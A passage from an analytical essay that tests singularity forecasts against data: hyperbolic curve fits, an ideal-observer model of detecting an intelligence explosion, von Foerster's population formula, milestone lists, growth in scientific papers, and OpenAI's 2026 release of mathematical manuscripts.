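Cam Pedersen's half-satirical essay shows what happens without these safeguards. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, collected five series: scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models; the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys; the time between major model releases; the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot; and the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour. Pedersen fitted each one with the hyperbola

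x(t) = k / (t_s − t) + c,

which reaches infinity at the date t_s. When the five series had to share a date and all counted equally, the best date was always the latest one that the search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant t_s is practically a straight line, and a straight line fitted the combined data best.

Pedersen then searched for the best singularity date, t_s, separately in each series. Four series had none, because the fit kept improving as t_s moved further into the future. Only the count of papers about emergence had a best date, a Tuesday in 2034, which the essay gives to the millisecond.

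Pedersen acknowledges in the essay that the date depended entirely on this one series. Without it, the date moved back to the edge of the search range, while removing any other series left the date unchanged. The Copilot series had only two points, so a curve with two adjustable parameters fits it perfectly whatever the date. When a reader found three wrong exam scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

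Pedersen's caveats omit a more basic error. The test compares a hyperbola with a straight line on an ordinary scale, but steady exponential growth also curves upwards on that scale. The hyperbola's relative steepening, its second derivative divided by its first, is 2/(t_s − t). For an exponential with growth rate *g*, the same ratio is *g*. The two curves therefore match best when t_s lies about 2/*g* years after the middle of the data. If a count of papers doubles every three and a half years, *g* is 0.2. A fit to data centred on 2024 will then put the singularity around 2034, and a fit made ten years later, to data centred on 2034, will put it around 2044.

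Pedersen fitted tokens per dollar on a logarithmic scale, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, but fitted the paper count without converting it. The two series could therefore have grown in the same way and still led to opposite conclusions. The essay's claim that machines improve at a constant rate while human excitement accelerates depends partly on this difference. Exam scores could not have indicated a singularity in any case, because they cannot exceed 100 per cent.

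A fairer test would also have fitted an exponential to the paper count. Even if the hyperbola had fitted better, its date would have applied only to what researchers write about. Pedersen concedes that it is "the date when AI emergence research goes vertical".

### What an ideal observer could detect

An intelligence explosion would leave little time to collect more data. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how soon an observer could recognise one under nearly perfect conditions. Its model uses the feedback loop in which AI does all the research on AI, but replaces smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times.

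In their model, each improvement multiplies the level of capability *A* by 1 + *h*. Improvements arrive at an average rate proportional to A^e, where *e* measures how strongly progress feeds on itself, so each one multiplies that rate by (1 + h)^e. If *e* is above zero, which is equivalent to a returns parameter *r* above 1, the model produces a finite-time singularity, and randomness affects only its date.

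The observer sees the first *n* waits and has to decide between two explanations. Either improvements arrive at a constant average rate, which means steady exponential growth, or the rate has risen with every improvement from the beginning. Let ℓ = e · ln(1 + h) be the rise in the logarithm of the rate per improvement. For small ℓ, the number of improvements needed is about

n = (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3),

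where *z* depends on the accepted chance of error. At 5 per cent, *z* is 1.645 and the formula becomes 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3).

The cube root arises for the same reason as in the doubling-time example. After *k* improvements the two explanations differ by *k*ℓ, and the next wait provides evidence proportional to (*k*ℓ)². Over *n* waits, the evidence adds up to roughly ℓ²*n*³, so the *n* required grows with the cube root of 1/ℓ². If each improvement is an eighth as large, the observer needs only four times as many, and reaches a decision sooner because smaller improvements come more often.

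Li and colleagues converted this to months using central estimates from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which give an *e* of 0.39 and an *r* of about 1.39. They assumed that capability initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. With these values, the smooth formula reaches infinity after 16.7 months.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left | 5–95% range of time left |
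|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| 100% (doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1–0.6 months |

If progress consists of many small steps, the observer recognises the acceleration when capability has risen less than fourfold and most of the time before the singularity is still left. If each step doubles capability, the observer doesn't recognise the acceleration until capability has risen 512-fold and improvements arrive about eleven times as fast as at the start.

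Almost every assumption makes the observer's task easier. The observer sees each improvement as soon as it arrives, knows the original rate and knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next. Any acceleration starts with the first observation. The observer also decides only once, because repeating the test after every improvement would create many more chances for a false alarm.

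Relaxing these assumptions makes the task harder. If the original rate is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the observer to need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved it. For 1 per cent improvements, the observer would need about 207 improvements instead of 130 and would decide after about nine months. If the speed-up per improvement is also unknown and may be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations is enough.

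Outside the model, people can't observe improvements directly either. They see papers, product releases and test scores, and even these counts can change, as they did when OpenAI withdrew some of its October mathematics findings.

Even an observer who has correctly detected the acceleration cannot tell exactly when the singularity will occur. If each improvement doubles capability, the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5 per cent chance of being below 2.1 times and a 5 per cent chance of being above 7.1 times. This relative uncertainty stays the same however close the singularity is. Uncertainty about *r* adds much more. With an illustrative range for *r* of about 0.7 to 2.1, there is a 74 per cent chance that *r* exceeds 1. Even if it does, the smooth formula gives a 15 per cent chance that the singularity is more than five years away.

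The singularity may not have a date. Ord had argued that any fixed delay in the feedback loop between making an improvement and using it for research removes the singularity, however high *r* is, and Li and colleagues proved this for a version of their model. With a three-month delay and an *r* of 1.39, capability follows the double exponential path, and its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

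Li and colleagues stress that their figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development. Whether the observer has ten months left or less than two weeks depends on the size of an improvement, and no one has measured a direct counterpart to that quantity in AI development.

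## Singularity dates drawn from population, output and lists of milestones

Records of AI progress cover only a few years, but estimates of world population go back thousands of years, and some lists of great events start with the Big Bang. Several people have fitted curves to these longer records and used them to predict a date for the singularity. One of those dates, Friday 13 November 2026, has just passed.

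### A population that was to reach infinity

The physicist Heinz von Foerster published that date in *Science* in 1960, together with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete. The three authors suggested that people, who can communicate, instead form coalitions against nature, so that a larger population might grow faster. They fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s:

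N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling would take about 33 years. By 2016 the population would be doubling about every five years, and by the end of 2025 every six months, as Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out.

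Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). For three decades it did better than the professionals. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who writes that standard projections "repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s" and that the hyperbola beat them. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* with the title *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

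| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

The growth rate began to fall long before the population dropped below the formula's curve. It peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives only 1.55 per cent for that year. After that the actual rate fell while the formula's kept rising, and the two crossed around 1975. But the population was by then so far above the curve that it stayed above it for almost two more decades. A test for acceleration should therefore use the growth rate, because a level can stay on or above an accelerating curve long after the acceleration has ended.

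Population left the curve because people had fewer children as contraception spread, more women went to school and took jobs, and more families moved to cities. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility" of such a choice. This is slightly unfair, because the paper ended by recommending that people halve the birth rate. SciTechDaily reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that it was tongue-in-cheek. In Rocha's reading, its larger point was that past data cannot predict the future of a system that regulates itself.

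The choice of day was also a joke. Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The formula failed because it required tens of billions more people than exist. Passing 13 November would not by itself refute it, since the margin runs into 2032.

Even that margin was too narrow, because it allows only for scatter around a hyperbola, not for the possibility that a hyperbola is the wrong curve. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, but both would have needed an equation that the group chose in 1960 because it fitted the whole record. According to Birchenall, an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated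 population trends from the Neolithic, when farming spread, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a mechanism, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The model has two links.

- Each person has some small chance of inventing something that everyone can then use. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people.
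- Better technology feeds more people. As long as births absorb every gain and keep income near subsistence, the population grows in step with technology.

Together, these links make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the growth rule from the shapes section with *e* equal to 1. The population therefore follows von Foerster's hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1.

Kremer tested the idea on regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with the most people should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them. As predicted, Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, where the inhabitants had died out. This is evidence for the first link, but there are only five cases,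 and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals that people could tame.

The second link broke in the twentieth century, when richer people began to have fewer children, so past population growth can't simply be extrapolated. Some economists think AI could restart the process, because a richer economy can build more chips to run AI systems that could do research. Li and colleagues trace the finite-time models now applied to AI back to the 1960 paper.

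Output follows a different hyperbola from population. Bellina and colleagues find that world output since the year 700 rises with the inverse *square* of the time left before the singularity, which corresponds to an *e* of one half. Each doubling of output raises its growth rate by about 41 per cent, whereas each doubling of population doubles the population growth rate.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps

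The economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into modes, or periods with a constant growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) and later articles, he argues that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. He thinks machine intelligence could start another mode, in which the economy doubles at least every three months and possibly every week.

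That range comes from the size of the earlier jumps. Growth was nearly 280 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 60 times as fast again under industry. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 280 gives a little under three weeks. But two jumps are a very small sample for estimating the size of a third, and an even weaker basis for predicting when it would come.

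In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added random shocks to the smooth curve. In his model, world output grows faster as it gets larger, but the shocks push it up or down at every moment. Roodman estimated the strength of both effects from data going back to 10,000 BCE, then calculated how likely output was to reach infinity by any given year. The median date was 2047. Roodman does not expect infinite output and takes the result as a sign that the economic system is unstable. When he added exhaustible natural resources to the model, the economy could also collapse.

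Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, objected in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few jumps. Published population estimates for the year 1, for example, range from about 170 million to 400 million, and those for the year 1000 from about 250 million to 350 million. Depending on the pair chosen, the population grew by 0.07 per cent a year over that millennium or shrank by 0.05 per cent. Von Foerster's formula gives growth of 0.067 per cent a year, which is barely within that range and almost three times the average rate it gives for the preceding five thousand years. It also puts the population in the year 1 at 95 million, well below any of these estimates.

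Output figures are less reliable than population figures, because most early ones are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income. Historians also fill gaps between dates with better data by assuming steady change, so a smooth curve fitted to the figures will partly reflect that assumption.

The random shocks in Roodman's model allow for an Industrial Revolution without a separate growth mode. But by Roodman's own account, the economy grew faster during industrialisation than the model predicted, and more slowly in recent decades. Because the model treats shocks as independent from one moment to the next, long runs of deviations in one direction suggest that something is missing from it.

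The smooth curve is also simpler. A hyperbola has three numbers to estimate, while three exponential modes have six: a level, three growth rates and two dates. With 24 data points, the Bayesian information criterion described in the previous section favours the modes only if their squared errors add up to about a third less than the hyperbola's. Whether they do depends on which estimates for ancient times are used.

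In both accounts, growth is far faster today than it was before farming. If nothing new happens, the hyperbola implies that growth should be speeding up now, while Hanson's modes imply a steady rate until the next jump. The best data count against the hyperbola. Since the 1960s, population growth has slowed by more than half and world output has not accelerated. These data don't settle whether AI will cause a jump, but the date 2047 depends on an acceleration that has been absent for half a century.

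### Great events and the gaps between them

Another method is to list the most important events in history and check whether they come closer together over time. The physicist Theodore Modis did this in 2002 using thirteen sources, and *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reprints the result. The list has 28 milestones, each a cluster of related events with an average date. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used the data to plot the time from each event to the next against the time before the present. The points fall along a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

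| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of the time before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 80 million | 38% |
| Emergence of *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |
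| Modern physics, radio, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The values in the last column hardly change over seven orders of magnitude. For 26 of the 27 gaps in the whole list, the gap is between 35 and 75 per cent of the time from the earlier event to 2000. Either change in the universe has accelerated with remarkable regularity for more than ten billion years, or people who list great events tend to place each one about halfway between the previous event and their own time.

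Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from computing power, not from the chart, as *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) explains. He expected the machines built each year to exceed the combined capacity of all human brains a billionfold by then, but never explained why a billion was the right threshold.

### How a list can produce its own singularity

Selection can create the falling line in a few steps.

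1. **Recent events leave more evidence.** Fossils and ruins record a small part of what happened, while newspapers and archives record far more than anyone can use.
2. **Authors merge distant events and separate recent ones.** Modis' sixth milestone combines the Cambrian explosion of animal life with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which arose over more than 200 million years. The automobile and the transistor belong to different milestones 50 years apart.
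3. **The present limits every gap.** The next event on the list must fall between the last one and the author's own time. An event from a hundred years ago can't have a gap of more than a hundred years, whereas one from a billion years ago can have a gap of hundreds of millions.
4. **The scale makes the fit look excellent.** Time before the present shrinks by a factor of about three billion over Modis' list. If gaps followed the line only to within a factor of two, the line would still account for about 99 per cent of their variation on logarithmic scales.

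The third step does not force the line to fall evenly. An author could space 28 events equally, but the list would then have one entry for roughly the last 570 million years. A short list that includes dinosaurs, fire, farming and steam engines must have shorter gaps towards the present.

Suppose people settle an island in the year 0 and its boatbuilders make one notable improvement every 25 years, without any acceleration, for 3,200 years. A historian in 1600 writes a short chronicle that begins with the first boats, then gives the improvement made halfway between then and 1600, then the one halfway through the remaining period, and so on. Another historian does the same in 3200.

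| Entry | Chronicle of 1600: year | Gap to the next | Chronicle of 3200: year | Gap to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 1600 | 800 |
| 3 | 1200 | 200 | 2400 | 400 |
| 4 | 1400 | 100 | 2800 | 200 |
| 5 | 1500 | 50 | 3000 | 100 |
| 6 | 1550 | 25 | 3100 | 50 |
| 7 | 1575 | | 3150 | 25 |
| 8 | | | 3175 | |

Every entry in both chronicles is true, and in each chronicle every gap is half as long as the one before. If the halving continued, the older chronicle would reach a singularity in 1600 and the newer one in 3200. The later historian leaves out everything between the years 0 and 1600, including six of the seven events that the earlier historian considered milestones.

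### Do independent lists agree?

Kurzweil anticipated the charge of selection and plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. All showed the same falling line. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, made a more precise case in 2018. He fitted hyperbolas to the Modis–Kurzweil list and to one that the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently, which runs from the origin of life to the information revolution. As Bellina and colleagues give them, the fitted numbers of milestones per year are

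2.054 / (2029 − t) for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 1.886 / (2027 − t) for Panov's.

The two dates are only two years apart, and von Foerster's is close to both. Korotayev thinks the pace of change will more likely start to slow around that time, and he does not expect an explosion.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For an event more than a thousand years old, moving the singularity date by 20 years changes the predicted gap by less than 2 per cent. On Modis' list, only the four gaps after the Renaissance, the industrial revolution, modern physics and the transistor therefore help much in estimating the date. Two authors who know the same modern history will probably choose similar recent turning points, even if they have never read each other's work.

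Von Foerster's date is not independent confirmation either. Bellina and colleagues point out that his hyperbola describes the number of people, whereas in the milestone lists only the rate of events follows a hyperbola, and the number of milestones follows a logarithmic function. They argue that different processes produced the two patterns and that earlier writers were wrong to equate them.

Comparing milestone lists by independent authors can rule out one person's quirks, but not a bias that they all share because they live at the same time. Testing for that bias requires comparing lists from different periods. The singularity date should be the same in each list if the acceleration is real, but later in more recent lists if it comes from the authors' viewpoint.

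Older examples use different methods. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams proposed that each phase of human thought lasts the square root of the length of the previous one in years. A phase of 300 years is followed by one of about 17 and then one of about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. Adams noted that the limit would move to about 2025 if the 300-year phase lasted a century longer. In 1983 the astronomer Gerald Hawkins used a list of "mindsteps", such as writing, printing and the computer, to calculate a limit of 2053, with the next step due in 2021.

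These dates differ, ranging from 1921 to 2053. Hawkins' date is later than the two from newer lists, so the dates do not get steadily later with the year of writing, as they would if the simplest account of bias were right. But every writer placed the limit within about 70 years of their own time, although the histories they extrapolated covered thousands or billions of years. A better test would use chronicles written in, say, 1700, 1800 and 1900, with the same number of entries from each.

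### The milestones that were due by 2021

Modis later checked the list against events that came after it. The method assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so the complexity added is one divided by that time. Modis fitted two curves to these values, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the yearly gains of a logistic process, and converted both into dates.

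| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis calls the first curve exponential, but it is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years, so it leads to a finite-time singularity. Each gap between milestones is about 2.1 times shorter than the one before, so the infinitely many milestones after the 33rd would all arrive within a year of it. Modis reports that none of the five milestones appeared and that there had been "many small ones but nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy".

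If that judgment is right, the exponential reading has failed a forecast based on data fixed in 2002, which is far better evidence than another good fit to the past. The evidence against Korotayev's version is weaker. Read as a rule for the gaps between milestones, his curve puts the next ones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026, so fewer are overdue. The same 28 events give a singularity in about 2021, one in 2029 or none, depending on the curve.

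The exponential's failure is also weak evidence for the logistic. Modis says the two curves fit the data about equally well except at the last point, the 45-year gap between the milestone of about 1950 and the internet. The exponential predicts a gap of about 29 years. So the claim that change has already peaked rests largely on one interval, which is long because Modis counts nothing between Sputnik and the internet as a milestone. If he had included the microprocessor of 1971, the 45-year gap would have been split into gaps of 21 and 24 years, and the chart would have shown no slowdown.

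Modis therefore judges his own forecast and has a published conclusion to defend. Someone who believed progress was accelerating could list deep learning in 2012, messenger RNA vaccines in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in 2026, and claim that the milestones had arrived almost on Korotayev's schedule. Modis would presumably answer that these belong to one cluster. The paper suggests that achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, together with a crewed mission to Mars, could count as a single milestone in 2033, as radio, cars and aeroplanes did earlier.

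The method has no rule for how large a cluster may be, so neither side is breaking one. Even the original sources disagreed about what kind of event belongs on the list. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, who supplied one of the thirteen lists, also named two future milestones: human activity devastating other species and the environment, and then humans disappearing.

A fair count would need a rule for identifying clusters, set in advance, and judges with no stake in any forecast. The judges would also have to wait the same length of time after each period before assessing it, since nobody in 1995 could have known how important the internet would become. With a 30-year wait, the milestones due between 2009 and 2021 could not all be judged until 2051, which is later than every date that Korotayev, Roodman and Kurzweil proposed.

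## What counts of papers and patents can show

Publishers and patent offices record and date papers and patents without waiting to see whether they will matter. Unlike a list of milestones, counts of these records therefore don't depend on a historian's judgment. But they give a trivial paper as much weight as a great one.

### Three and a half centuries of papers

Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer of the quantitative study of science, found in the mid-twentieth century that the scientific literature doubled roughly every 10 to 15 years. He expected this growth to slow, following an S-curve, as research ran short of people and money.

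*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) fits two models of growth to data from four databases that together cover 1665 to 2018. A single exponential gives growth of 4.10 per cent a year, or a doubling time of 17.3 years. Successive exponentials with different rates fit the data much better.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
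| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The growth rate of the literature rose, fell and rose again, and since 1952 it has been lower than it was in the mid-19th century. The literature has therefore grown enormously over two centuries without a lasting rise in that rate. Price's ceiling had not appeared by 2018, since a single exponential curve fitted all publications better than a single S-curve did.

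The early figures are uncertain because only one of the four databases reaches back before 1800, and the missing years in the others were filled in statistically. In the physical and technical sciences, the fitted growth rate from 1793 to 1810 is 22.78 per cent a year, which Bornmann and colleagues leave for others to explain. Recent figures also depend on the database. An earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz, which used only the selective Web of Science, found growth of 2.96 per cent a year between 1980 and 2012. At that rate the literature doubles in 24 years instead of 14.

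The analysis would also have been slow to detect a recent change, because it uses the running total of all papers ever published. If yearly output had long grown by 5 per cent a year and that rate suddenly doubled to 10 per cent, five years later the running total would still be growing by only 6.2 per cent a year.

More papers need not mean more productive scientists. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of over 40,000 researchers who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. The researchers' papers had more co-authors over time. When Fanelli and Larivière divided the credit for each paper among its co-authors, they found that output per scientist had not risen overall and had mostly fallen, so the literature grew because there were more scientists.

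Even a perfect count of papers would not show how much each one adds to technology. If every paper improved technology by the same proportion, growth of 5.08 per cent a year in the number of papers published annually would mean acceleration, with technology's growth rate doubling every 14 years. If every paper added the same fixed amount, the same count would mean steady exponential growth. If later papers add less than earlier ones, as falling research productivity suggests, technology could be slowing down while the number of papers keeps doubling.

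### Papers written with AI

Output has grown faster on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. arXiv collected its first million papers between 1991 and the end of 2014, and its second million in only about seven more years. Monthly submissions rose from about 16,000 in spring 2021 to about 24,000 in late 2024, or 12 per cent a year. That is more than twice the rate for science as a whole, although some of the growth comes from researchers who used to publish only in journals. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted about 102,000 papers about AI in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, which is growth of 9 per cent a year.

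Language models have since made papers easier to write. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues examined about two million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. They used a statistical detector to estimate when each author began writing with a language model, then compared these adopters' output with that of similar authors who hadn't begun using one. Adopters posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on a biology server and a social science server. The gains were largest for researchers at Asian institutions, many of whom must write in a foreign language.

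A gain of this kind can look like acceleration for a while. Suppose a field's output of papers grows by 5 per cent a year, and over three years all its researchers adopt a tool that lets them write a third more. Growth rises to about 15 per cent a year, then falls back to 5 per cent once everyone has the tool. In the second year, the growth rate would appear to have tripled, although nobody was discovering anything faster.

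Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at quality. More complex prose went with a better chance of journal publication among papers written without a language model, but a worse chance among those written with one. Polished writing therefore no longer helps editors recognise good work.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, covers older kinds of machine learning as well as language models. Natural scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered a nearly 5 per cent narrower range of topics. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so the threefold difference does not measure AI's effect on a given scientist's output.

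Carelessness has become more common too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that did not exist. This rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Such papers are still rare, but they show that some authors no longer read what they cite.

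Paper counts also change when editors change what they accept. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because language models had made them so easy to produce. Any later dip in the section's count will partly reflect that decision.

### A forecast based on counts of AI papers

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, used counts of AI systems and papers to argue that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. They fitted a sum of three S-curves, one for each wave of AI, to the running total of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The third curve is steepest in mid-2024. They also fitted a single S-curve to the running total of AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023. It is steepest in late 2024 and levels off at about 389,000 papers.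 They conclude that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts another.

Much of this conclusion follows from the choice of model. Each S-curve has a ceiling, so a sum of three cannot grow without limit, whatever data it is fitted to. The exception for a new breakthrough removes most of the rest of the conclusion, because a singularity in I. J. Good's sense would consist of AI making such breakthroughs.

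A close fit is weak evidence for any one formula here, because a running total rises smoothly almost regardless of what happens, and many formulas can account for over 99.9 per cent of its variation. Jin and colleagues also tried the log-periodic power law, which analysts use to describe financial bubbles. It grows in ever faster waves towards a critical date, at which it breaks down. On their main criterion, where lower is better and statisticians usually ignore differences below 2, this formula scored 168.88 for the total number of AI systems and the three S-curves scored 168.55. On this criterion, a curve with a critical date therefore described the history of AI about as well as one without. The S-curves fitted clearly better for systems built by universities alone, and their average percentage error was smaller throughout.

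With Jin and colleagues' values, the arXiv fit gives a testable prediction that the yearly gain will peak at about 31,500 papers in late 2024, fall from 2025 onwards and reach about 17,000 in 2030. The data end almost two years before that peak, with the total at only 35 per cent of the supposed ceiling, so the whole decline is extrapolation. For papers on language, the same method puts the peak in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, but the yearly number of such papers plainly did not start to fall then.

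Even a correct forecast would be little evidence for or against a singularity, because AI's capability can grow faster or slower than the number of papers about it. Papers on AI could become rarer because companies keep their methods secret, or because one AI system does the work of a hundred research groups and reports it in a single document. They could also become more common because language models write them.

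### Producing, checking and absorbing a result

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. How large the release was depends on what one counts. ArXiv receives several thousand mathematics papers a month, so by number of papers the release was about a week's normal supply. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, wondered whether it was the biggest single day in the history of mathematics.

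| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Manuscripts published | 722 |
| Manuscripts remaining a day later | 719 |
| Families of related results | 372 |
| Families in which OpenAI claims a complete solution | about 234 |
| Families with a complete proof in Lean | about 156 |

The manuscripts were cheap to produce. OpenAI says that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each published family cost about eleven times that, and the lower end of that range is still less than a month of a mathematician's salary. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only what it judged significant enough, so the table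 can't be used to calculate a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also release the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

Checking has taken longer. Within a day OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others, because a sign error in one of the three had invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Since one error removed three papers from the count, the 722 manuscripts are not all independent discoveries.

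Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but worries about those without a Lean proof, which make up more than half. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

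A Lean proof also leaves some checking to do. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The formal proof may also differ from the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, nobody has checked the written proof, and the Lean proof that was checked is hard to read.

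Absorbing a result, or understanding it well enough to use it, can lag far behind checking it. One example is OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, a step towards another of the Millennium Prize problems. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists declared themselves satisfied that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem. But they wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

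The same difficulty applies to the October manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive, saying that the ones he read cited other authors better than before. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises clearer exposition and better citations in future releases.

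There is little evidence so far of how quickly others build on such results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points, published in May, has "already inspired further developments", but this is the company's own assessment. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results among the ten reused recent ideas from the literature without citing them properly. If so, AI quickly absorbed human work, and readers would have credited it with more new ideas than it had.

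The distinction matters for any feedback loop in research, because an unread proof does not make the next proof easier. But later AI systems may use results that no person understands, and human reading speed would then no longer be a limit. The evidence would be new verified theorems that depend on the October ones, and such dependencies are easy to trace in Lean code.

### What the date on a patent means

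A patent office checks every application before it grants a patent, but the examiner only decides whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious. Each patent has a filing date, a publication date and a grant date. In most countries, the office publishes an application 18 months after the first filing. The patent, if it is granted, often comes two years or more after the application. An invention in an application first filed on the day of OpenAI's October release will normally stay secret until April 2028.

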